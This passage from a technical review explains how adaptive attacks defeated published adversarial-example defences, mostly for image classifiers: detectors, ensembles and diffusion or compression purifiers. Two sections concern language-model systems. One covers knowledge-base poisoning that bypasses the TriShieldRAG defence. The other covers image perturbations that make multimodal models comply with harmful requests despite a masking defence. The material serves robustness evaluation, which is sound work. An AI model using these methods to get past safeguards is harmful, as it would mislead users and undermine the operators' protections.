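On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly rejected 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to the defence, which applied EOT with 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of these adversarial examples, while rejecting 4.5% of clean images. They had also tried backpropagating through the test, but this worked less well.

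Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious warning sign in these results, partly because the paper reported little besides detection rates. To find out what a successful attack would have to achieve, they split the statistic in two:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}.$$

The term $s_1$ measures sensitivity to noise and is large if noise often changes the prediction to class $i$. The term $s_2$ measures confidence as the predicted class's lead without noise. An image passes if the sum of the two terms is small.

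The invented numbers below show how different attacks fare against a threshold of 3. The average lead with noise is $-s_1$.

| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Smallest successful perturbation | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | Rejected |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 25 | 5 | Rejected |
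| Wrong class, ordinary confidence, stable under noise | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation and stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back. PGD keeps raising its loss long after it has fooled the classifier, so the wrong class ends up with a far larger lead than the correct class has on a clean image. EOT makes the wrong answer survive noise but does not limit the lead. A measurement by Roth and colleagues fits this account: their PGD examples were on average 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary in ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.27 for clean images.

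An attacker therefore needs an image that the classifier gets wrong, but with confidence and sensitivity to noise no higher than for an ordinary clean image. The attacker can ignore the thresholds, class pairs and standardisation, because an image that matches clean images on these two measures will usually pass whatever they are.

Tramèr and colleagues met the first two requirements with a single loss. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

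$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

Logit matching, a feature adversary aimed at the network's last layer, fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A more elaborate version, which uses ten kinds of noise and needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image, caught 10%. It probably did worse because a detector that runs more tests has to make each one more lenient to keep the same false-positive rate.

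They applied EOT to the matching loss to deal with the remaining sensitivity to noise. Detection fell to 0%, so the adversarial images passed the detector more reliably than clean ones. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently presented a very similar attack.

The original adaptive attack also used EOT, but its loss rewarded ever greater confidence. Logit matching was far more effective even without EOT, which suggests that excess confidence was the larger obstacle. The method relies on a classifier whose logits are easy to steer, so Tramèr and colleagues expect it to fail against an adversarially trained classifier. They leave open how well the detector would work with one.

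### Two checks that pull in opposite directions

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a detector with two separate checks. The noise check rejects an image if Gaussian noise changes the predicted probabilities too much. The step check runs an attack on the image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many gradient steps. The reasoning is that a natural image lies close to a decision boundary, but random noise rarely moves it across. An altered image should usually lack one of these properties.

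Yu and colleagues supported this with an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack that ignored the detector produced images so sensitive to noise that the noise check alone separated them perfectly from clean ones. When the attack was also designed to reduce that sensitivity, its images began to pass the noise check after about 100 attack steps. But from about then on, the images needed more and more steps to leave the wrong class, and by attack step 400 the step check could distinguish most of them from clean images. Yu and colleagues called this a fundamental trade-off for the attacker. Against their strongest attack on ImageNet, they reported that the detector caught only 49% of adversarial examples while rejecting 20% of clean images.

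That attack minimised a sum of four terms,

$$L=\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4.$$

- $L_1$ makes the classifier choose the wrong class.
- $L_2$ keeps the probabilities stable under noise.
- $L_3$ makes the prediction change after one gradient step towards another class.
- $L_4$ makes it change after one gradient step away from the wrong class.

The noise term $L_2$ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, while $L_3$ and $L_4$ pull it back towards the boundary. Minimising a sum of such terms trades one check off against another, and the image that minimises the sum may fail one of them. Suppose that $m$ is an image's depth inside the wrong class, that the noise check passes it if $m\ge2$, and that the step check passes it if $m\le3$. Let the noise loss be $10/m$ and the step loss be $m$. Their sum is smallest at $m=\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, which fails the step check. Halving the weight of the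 noise loss moves the minimum to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, which passes both checks. But for another image, with an acceptable range from 3 to 4, the original weight works and the halved one fails, so neither weight works for both images.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser would minimise all four terms at once, and suspected that $L_1$ would dominate. They also thought BPDA unsuitable for $L_3$ and $L_4$, because it needs a function that is already almost differentiable. Instead of looking for better weights, they searched directly for a point that would pass both checks:

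1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong. It should be stable under noise but may be too far from the boundary.
2. Draw a straight line from the clean image to this adversarial image and test the midpoint.
3. If the midpoint passes the noise check but fails the step check, it is too deep inside the wrong class, so continue in the half nearer the clean image. If it fails the noise check but passes the step check, continue in the other half.
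4. Stop at a wrongly classified point that passes both checks. If a point fails both, start again with a new adversarial image.

(The paper's formula and its update rule measure position from opposite ends of the line, so one of them must be a misprint. The steps above follow its explanation.)

In the example with depths from 2 to 3, a search that starts with an adversarial image at depth 8 tests depth 4, which is too deep, and then depth 2, which passes. Every point on the line is within the budget because both ends are. The attack needs no weights and no gradient from either check.

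An earlier version tested 1,000 points along each line. This took several minutes per image because every test runs the detector's own attack. The earlier version also sometimes missed an acceptable point within a ten-thousandth of one end. The binary search reaches that precision in fourteen halvings. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with 0% detection on both.

The trade-off that Yu and colleagues measured may still be real, but they compared typical values across 1,000 images along the path of one attack, and an attacker needs only one acceptable point per image. Their experiment also shows that neither check would have worked alone. Adding a noise term to the loss defeated the noise check, and ordinary attacks already passed the step check. The reported robustness therefore depended on both checks, and an attacker could not ignore either.

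Another problem was that the code's PGD attack used the gradient itself, whereas PGD with an ℓ∞ budget normally uses only the gradient's sign. The clue was a large gap between two losses that usually perform about equally well. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits. The cross-entropy gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$ for a confident prediction and close to 1 for an uncertain one, so without the sign, an attack hardly changes an image that the model classifies confidently.

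The step check used the same kind of update, so its step count depended heavily on the classifier's confidence, although it was meant to indicate the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the gradient's sign, but its designers told them they had left it out on purpose.

### Removing a conflict by fixing the target

Conflicting loss terms don't always require a different kind of search. Temporal Dependency, a 2019 detector for speech recognition, transcribes the whole recording and its first part separately, then rejects the recording if the two transcriptions disagree over that part. An attacker might add a loss term that makes the transcription of the first part match the current transcription of the whole, but that term's target would keep changing as the other term altered the whole transcription.

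Tramèr and colleagues chose the target phrase in advance and pushed both transcriptions towards it, using only the beginning of the phrase for the shorter one, so the two terms were compatible. The detector can pick the length of the first part at random, so they attacked the first quarter, half and three quarters of the recording at once.

The attack always produced the chosen phrase and always passed the detector. The median perturbation it needed was 46 on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an undefended system. The detector's designers had tried an almost identical loss, but their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. They should have recognised this as a sign that the attack was faulty. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an implementation error but could not confirm it because the attack code was not public.

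### Only the predicted class's detector counts

Asymmetrical adversarial training, a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues, gives each class its own detector. Each detector learns through adversarial training to give low scores to perturbed images from other classes. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and only the detector for that label can reject it.

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks, because it was simple, nothing in it seemed likely to mask gradients, and its designers had tested it with an attack made specifically for it. But that attack's loss was flawed. After fooling the classifier, the attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all classes except the true one.

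Suppose an attack has made the classifier label an image of a cat as "dog". The defence then checks only the dog detector, and a detector accepts images that score above 0. The dog detector gives −3 and the deer detector gives −1. The attack works on the deer detector because its score is higher, and may raise it to 5. This uses the attack's budget on a score that doesn't affect the decision, and the image is still rejected because the dog detector still gives −3.

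Raising the score for whatever class the classifier currently predicts would be better, but any progress is lost if the prediction switches to a third class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore fixed a target class $t$ and maximised

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}z_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x') & \text{if this margin is below } \kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the classifier's logits, $h_t$ is the target class's detector and $\kappa$ is a small constant. The attack pushes the classifier only until the target class leads by $\kappa$, because the defence doesn't use the classifier's confidence. It then works on the one relevant detector, and returns to the classifier if the lead shrinks. Since the loss switches between its two goals instead of adding them, it needs no weight to balance them.

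Running this for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 PGD steps per class, lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. The perturbation budget was 8/255 and the false-positive rate was 5%.

The defence also has a generative version that drops the ordinary classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Here the detectors for the true class and the target class both matter. The original attack only raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which can fail to change the prediction because the true class's score may rise too. For example, if an image of a cat goes from scoring 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog" to scoring 9 and 7, the attack's loss has improved by 3 but the prediction is still "cat". An attack that first made the target's score overtake the others reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

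Unlike the two noise-based detectors, this defence kept some robustness. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so 11% and 37% may be close to the true values. Tramèr and colleagues suggest improving the training, because the true class's detector is trained only on clean images and so doesn't learn to keep its score high on perturbed ones.

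### A vote that fell to an imprecise attack

EMPIR, a 2020 defence by Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, takes a majority vote of three networks. For CIFAR-10, one network uses full numerical precision. The other two use 2-bit activations, one with 4-bit weights and the other with 2-bit weights. An attacker needs to make only two of the three networks agree on a wrong class.

Tramèr and colleagues started with a loss that they knew did not express this condition. They ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. The average and the vote can disagree in both directions. If the networks give a wrong class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, with the rest going to the true class, the vote is already wrong, but the average is only 0.37 and the attack keeps optimising against the third network. If the probabilities are 1.00, 0.40 and 0.40, the average is 0.60 and the attack appears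 to have succeeded, but the vote is still right.

Even so, an attack of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031. In the original evaluation, accuracy was 13.5% with a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large, although that attack ran for only 40 steps.

The attack evidently didn't need a precise objective here, plausibly because the three networks had learnt the same task from the same images, so a perturbation that hurt one tended to hurt the others. Targeting a third network would then take little away from the attack on the other two. With the noise and step checks, progress on one condition undid progress on the other. How precisely an attack has to be targeted seems to depend on whether its goals compete and how much budget it has to spare. Trying the simple version first takes little effort, and failure would have shown where more care was needed.

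EMPIR is also a weak example of a defence with one decisive part. Tramèr and colleagues list it among the defences whose important parts an attacker should target, but their attack treated all three networks alike. They leave open whether one network is harder to fool than the others.

They do conclude that ensembles of weak defences still appear weak. *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) had already argued this. People who expect the opposite usually assume that the defences fail independently. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, all three will miss only one attack in a thousand. But an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, and needs only one that gets past all three. The miss rates on a fixed set of attacks don't show whether such a perturbation exists.

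### Three layers and one working indicator

The number of layers in a defence can be misleading, as one built for question-answering systems shows. Many language-model systems answer questions from documents retrieved from a knowledge base, and an attacker who can add false documents may be able to control the answers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defends against this with three layers. The first screens each document separately, the second ranks the retrieved documents by trust, and the third takes a vote among language models from three companies.

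They tested it on 100 questions from each of two standard collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a published attack and a version changed to avoid the first layer. The table gives the share of questions on which the system returned the attacker's answer.

| Questions | Attack | No defence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Published | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Avoids the first layer | 56% | 62% |
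| HotpotQA | Published | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Avoids the first layer | 86% | 85% |

A record of each layer's decisions showed that the first layer produced almost all of the drop from 79% to 1%, although the result looks like a success for layered defence. It did so using a single indicator for one surface feature of the documents. Every false document scored exactly 0.500, and the layer blocked them only because its rule included scores equal to the 0.5 threshold. Once the attacker avoided the surface feature, the first layer blocked none of 500 documents.

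The other two layers did not make up for this, because both relied on the same retrieved documents. The trust score rises when a document agrees with the rest of the set, and false documents written to support one claim agree with each other. If the language models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted documents, which could be the genuine ones. In a separate test where every retrieved document was false, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded on 99% of questions. Using models from different companies gave little protection when they all read the same text.

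Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence gives no measurable protection against the modified attack, and that avoiding the indicator does not make the attack less effective. Their table suggests otherwise for Natural Questions, where the modification reduced the attack's success rate on the undefended system from 79% to 56%. An attacker who faces no defence would use the stronger, published version. The best attack tested on each system succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 62% with it on Natural Questions, and 89% and 85% on HotpotQA. By that measure the defence still helped a little, because it forced the attacker to use a less effective attack. The modified attack was deliberately minimal, though, and a better one might remove the difference.

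### A failed attack on the full defence

Sometimes an attack on every part of a defence at once fails, and evaluators have to decide what the failure means. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that read both images and text. These models represent an image as a sequence of tokens. The defence calculates how strongly each token influences the model's internal state and sets the most influential 5% to zero before the model answers. This reduced the success rate of most of the standard attacks tested to almost zero.

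They then tried three attacks designed for this defence. The most direct one replaced the all-or-nothing mask with a smooth approximation so gradients could pass through the whole system. After 10,000 steps, its loss had not fallen meaningfully. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient from the mask conflicted with the gradient of the attack's main goal.

Two less complete attacks did better. One added a penalty for relying on tokens that the defence would remove. The other applied the real mask at every step and used only the gradient through the tokens that remained. The table gives success rates for attacks meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

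| Budget | No defence | Defence, standard attack | Defence, penalty on influential tokens | Defence, real mask at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% |
| 64/256 | 68.18% | 0.00% | 26.36% | 31.82% |

The end-to-end attack's failure is poor evidence of robustness, since a simpler attack succeeded on up to 32% of requests. The simpler attack ignored how changing the image alters which tokens are masked, which may have helped. The influence scores are themselves gradients, so differentiating through them requires second derivatives, which could easily be a poor guide to the effect of a step large enough to be useful.

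Success rates of 19% and 32% are still well below those on the undefended model, so the mask may give real protection. But both successful attacks ran for only 1,000 steps, and without the defence, doubling the budget lowered the success rate from 82.73% to 68.18%, which is usually a sign of a faulty search. Each perturbed image had to work on requests that the attacker had not optimised it for, so poor generalisation may explain the drop. If it doesn't, the underlying attack was not finding the best perturbations.

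Further tests would help to distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. An evaluator could run the smooth version with a mask that removes only one token, or with no limit on the perturbation. If the loss still did not fall, the optimisation would probably be at fault. If the loss fell steadily and the attack failed only as the mask approached its normal size, the evidence for the defence would be much stronger.

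## Purifiers that rebuild the input with a generative model

A purifier tries to remove a perturbation by rebuilding the whole input with a generative model, rather than deleting the suspicious parts, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The generative model has learnt what natural images look like, so the purifier's designers expect the rebuilt image to keep the content and lose the perturbation. The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier isn't tied to any particular attack. But purifiers are often slow and random, which can make an attack fail regardless of how well they clean the image.

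### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues attacked two early purifiers, including PixelDefend. It uses a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, to search for the most probable image within ε of the input. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier against perturbations of up to 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the purifier and classifier together because the gradients would vanish and the computation would take too long. BPDA avoids both problems by using a simple stand-in for the purifier when computing gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. The stand-in works well because the purified image never differs from the input by more than ε.

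Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image. To classify $x$, the defence searches by gradient descent for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ most like $x$, then classifies $G(z)$. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through this search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, they fooled their weakest model on only 30% of images and their strongest on under 5%. Such low success rates for an unlimited attack are a clear sign of gradient masking.

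Athalye and colleagues first considered a perfect version of the defence. If the generator can produce an adversarial example itself, a perfect search will find it and return it unchanged. They therefore looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs:

$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish. On MNIST the attack succeeded on every image, with a perturbation about 1.46 times as large as for the classifier alone.

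These examples failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its imprecise search returns a slightly different image even when the generator could have matched the input exactly, and that difference was enough to undo the attack. BPDA succeeded against the real defence 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy at a normalised ℓ2 distance of about 0.005. The robustness therefore came more from the imprecise search than from the generator's model of digits, and a more precise search would have made Defense-GAN easier to break.

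### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models later became the standard choice for purification. In DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, the defence first mixes the input with Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n.$$

A denoising network then removes the noise in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each one. The setting $t^*$ determines how much noise the defence adds at the start. $t^*$ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a tenth of the way along a schedule that ends in pure noise. With a standard schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, five times the usual budget of 8.

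Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The theorem does not establish how close they are at $t^*=0.1$, or whether the classifier will be right after denoising. Too much noise also destroys the image's content. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier. They evaluated on 512 images, using AutoAttack with EOT over 20 noise draws.

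The attack may have failed because the denoiser was removing the perturbations, but it could also have failed because the noise changes on every run, the computation is very long, or the gradient was only approximate.

### The approximate gradient

Ordinary backpropagation through the denoising steps has to store the result of every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs only constant memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

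Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the attacker can backpropagate through all of them. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top left figure comes from Nie and colleagues, and the others come from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
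|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate with fewer steps | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradient lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 7 points, and changing only the attack raises it by almost 4. Changing both lowers accuracy by nearly 24 points. An evaluator who tested each change separately would have concluded that the original figure was roughly right.

BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was the weakest attack here and left 81.45% accuracy. Its usual stand-in for the purifier relies on the purified image staying close to the input, but Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that it doesn't. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance between an attacked image and its clean original rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification. This is also evidence against the idea that diffusion purifiers work by restoring the clean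 image.

The choice of gradient also affects ablations. GDMP, a related purifier, adds guidance, which keeps the image similar to the input during denoising. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two measures of similarity:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with EOT and the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
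| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The better attack shows that guidance does serious harm, probably because it gives the perturbation a second way to influence the result. Under BPDA, guidance seems to make no difference.

Later evaluators computed exact gradients with checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results during backpropagation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method and found that both DiffPure and GDMP were weaker than claimed. *ADBM* measured 45.83% for DiffPure, within about a point of Lee and Kim's figure. Because two different ways of computing the gradient gave such similar results, an inaccurate gradient probably explains little of the remaining 46%.

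### Length and randomness

The long computation doesn't explain much of the robustness either. When *ADBM* cut DiffPure's denoising steps from 100 to 10, robust accuracy fell from 45.83% to 41.02%, and clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 90.49% to 84.77%. With a deterministic denoiser, which adds no fresh noise between steps, robust accuracy was almost the same with 100 steps (41.21%) as with 10 (41.02%).

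These results also change how to interpret an ablation in the original paper. Nie and colleagues found 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 39.86% for a version with deterministic denoising. They suggested that the deterministic version was more vulnerable because it had less randomness. But with exact gradients, DiffPure falls to about 46% while the deterministic version stays at about 41%, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to about 5. The deterministic denoisers in the two evaluations are not identical, but the first evaluation probably measured the deterministic version almost correctly and greatly overestimated the robustness of the random one.

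Even with deterministic denoising, the purifier adds random noise at the start. Liu and Wei found that for images close to a given original, the variance in DiffPure's output due to the noise was about 170 times the variance due to the image. When they held the noise fixed, the purifier moved similar images closer together, shrinking a set of altered copies from an ℓ2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that did this more were more robust with fixed noise, so the denoiser seems to give some real protection.

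Liu and Wei cite a test in which DiffPure kept only 16.8% accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise in advance. They regard robustness with fixed noise as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove.

That seems too strict, because a white-box attacker doesn't normally know the noise in advance. The 16.8% describes a modified defence, as does the fixed-seed result for the generative classifier on MNIST. The randomness is masking a weakness if a single perturbation would fool the purifier on most draws and EOT fails to find it. If no such perturbation exists, the randomness protects the model, at least against an attacker who gets only one try.

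### One try or many

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected to testing each adversarial image only once, because a real attacker may be able to submit it again. They also argued that EOT can produce a poor attack direction, and designed an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable random draws.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) separated the effect of the gradients from that of the number of tries. They found errors in earlier attempts to compute exact gradients. For instance, a common software library rounded the time steps, so the backward pass could run the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. Other implementations averaged over too few draws or left out the gradient through guidance.

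When Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and tested each final image once, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy and GDMP kept 19.53%. Lee and Kim had already measured 46.84% and 51.13% for DiffPure with two different classifiers. Correct gradients therefore didn't lower DiffPure's single-test accuracy much further, though Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps and Lee and Kim used 200.

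Kassis and colleagues then purified each image ten times. Under the worst-case criterion, an attack succeeds if any of the ten results is misclassified. Against their majority-vote defence, it has to change the most common answer. Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image correctly after 85% of purifications. All ten results are correct only about 20% of the time, but the majority vote is correct about 99% of the time.

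The table gives results for DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The second row is Wang and colleagues' own measurement, which used PGD. Most of the other attacks were versions of AutoAttack.

| Attack | Correct on all ten tries | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| Standard attack, earlier gradients | 36.91% | not reported |
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Standard attack, corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
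| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Correcting the gradients lowers worst-case accuracy by about 20 points. With the corrected gradients, accuracy is still over 20 points higher under the majority vote than under the worst-case criterion. Worst-case accuracy, in the first column, is the relevant figure for a service that lets people resubmit an image. A service that can run ten purifications per image can use the majority-vote accuracy in the second column.

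Kassis and colleagues dismiss the difference between 17.19% and 10.16% as random variation. But 18 images out of 256 seems too many to ignore, and an evaluator should report the lower figure in any case. The second column better supports their claim that DiffHammer's special strategy is unnecessary, since the strategy gains only three images there. Against GDMP, the strategy did worse than the standard attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy by majority vote instead of 16.8%.

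### The denoiser as a target

Kassis and colleagues attribute DiffPure's weakness to its denoiser, a neural network that an attacker can fool. A small change to the input affects every denoising step, so an attack with accurate gradients can steer the purifier towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. They present this as a theorem about the attacker optimising the denoiser's parameters, but the network's weights never change. The theorem is mostly a probabilistic restatement of the fact that the gradient passes through the purifier, so support for their explanation has to come from the experiments.

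One of them compares the standard attack with *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at each of several denoising steps to disrupt the purifier. If accurate gradients are enough to steer the purifier, the extra losses should be unnecessary. Using the same corrected gradients against one ImageNet classifier, DiffAttack left 42.21% accuracy by majority vote and the standard attack left 32.81%. On CIFAR-10 the two were about equally strong. A more direct test would be to run a second, unrelated classifier on the purified images. If it also misclassified them, the attack must have corrupted the denoiser's output. If it classified them correctly, the first classifier would be the weak part.

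An attack that omits part of the gradient can make a defence seem much more robust than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This defence generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so an attack needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with one CIFAR-10 classifier. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and purified each attacked image 128 times. Only 2.73% of images were classified correctly every time, and 25.78% were classified correctly by majority vote.

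Their last attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily hide. It reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. However, it limits the perturbation by visual similarity instead of a norm, so it doesn't lower the 39.45% measured at 8/255. It does weaken a broader claim by Nie and colleagues that DiffPure defends against unseen kinds of attack. They reported 55% accuracy against one that shifts pixels.

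Exact gradients do not guarantee a complete attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) evaluates purifiers for the pages that AI agents read, and differentiates through every denoising step. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the attack on the second had not converged. At a budget of 128/255, the two still had 30% and 35% accuracy. An attacker who may alter the whole page could turn it plain grey at that budget, so unless random guessing would score about as well, the attack is probably still incomplete. These checks used only 20 and 10 pages. For text, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main diffusion purifiers.

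### Compressors that invent plausible detail

Image compressors can also act as purifiers, since they discard detail and reconstruct the picture from what remains. Learned compressors do this with neural networks. Some are trained only to keep the output close to the original, while others are also trained to make it look realistic, and invent details such as the texture of leaves. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue that realistic reconstructions are much harder to attack, and that gradient masking isn't the reason.

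They tested several compressors in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of the Hyperprior compressor, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 at 4/255. White-box PGD uses the compressor's own gradient, except for JPEG, where it uses a smooth approximation. The last two columns give accuracy under BPDA, first with the identity function and then with a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the compressor. White-box PGD used 10 steps, and the U-Net attack used 100.

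| Compressor | No attack | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

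Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. White-box PGD has no effect on it, but BPDA with the U-Net cuts its accuracy to below 1%. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 images, accuracy was 79.22% with the random numbers and 78.92% with the real gradient, so the real gradient gave the attacker almost no help.

CRDR with high realism appears to keep most of its accuracy, but only in the BPDA columns. White-box PGD, which uses CRDR's own gradient, is a stronger attack. With 400 steps instead of 10, it reduced accuracy to 19.22%, and to 6.46% at 8/255. HiFiC, also a realistic compressor, keeps only 11.83% accuracy after ten steps, less than ELIC, which doesn't aim for realism. Realism may help, but these compressors do not withstand attack well.

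### Is realism another form of gradient masking?

Räber and colleagues tested this in several ways, including increasing the budget, because an attack that follows useful gradients should succeed once the budget is large enough. With a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, CRDR fell to 0.26% with low realism and 1.30% with high realism. Success at a large budget is reassuring, but an attack may still miss adversarial examples within a smaller one.

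They also plotted the loss around attacked images, where a spiky surface suggests gradient masking. The standard deviation of the surface was 0.33 for CRDR with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, but only 0.05 for the classifier alone. This suggests that both versions of CRDR mask gradients to a similar degree.

The adaptive attacks also suggest that realism makes CRDR's gradient slightly less useful to an attacker, though the effect is far smaller than with Hyperprior. An attack that tried to distort the reconstruction as much as possible was weak. At 8/255, using gradients computed at a different realism setting lowered the high-realism version's accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%, while the low-realism version's own gradient remained the best for attacking it. At 16/255, BPDA with the U-Net reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for ten-step PGD.

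A long computation can mask gradients much more severely. An earlier defence by Räber and colleagues compressed the input repeatedly. With 50 rounds of JPEG at 8/255, an attack through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy, but an attack through only one left 7.10%. Repeated CRDR was also easier to attack through fewer rounds, and they acknowledge that standard PGD does not fully overcome its masking.

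Some of CRDR's advantage from realism looks genuine. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version keeps 19.22% accuracy and the low-realism version 7.68%. Part of this gap comes from their difference in clean accuracy, which is 62.02% and 46.14% respectively on the same images. But the high-realism version also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. The longer attacks had nearly converged, since going from 200 to 400 steps lowered the high-realism version's accuracy by only 0.72 points.

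An attack that brought the high-realism version down to about 8% at the same budget would overturn the conclusion. Every attack except the one that distorts the reconstruction used cross-entropy, so a sensible next step would be to try a loss based on logits or on matching another image's features. Measuring the slope of the loss over a wider area, which broke k-winners-take-all, would also be sensible. The failure of the U-Net stand-in is weak evidence that no such attack exists, because the stand-in can fail where another attack succeeds. When Räber and colleagues tried the stand-in on a diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without. PGD with EOT through a shortened version of that purifier reduced accuracy to about 20% at the same budget, though attacking 64 images took two days on two high-end processors.

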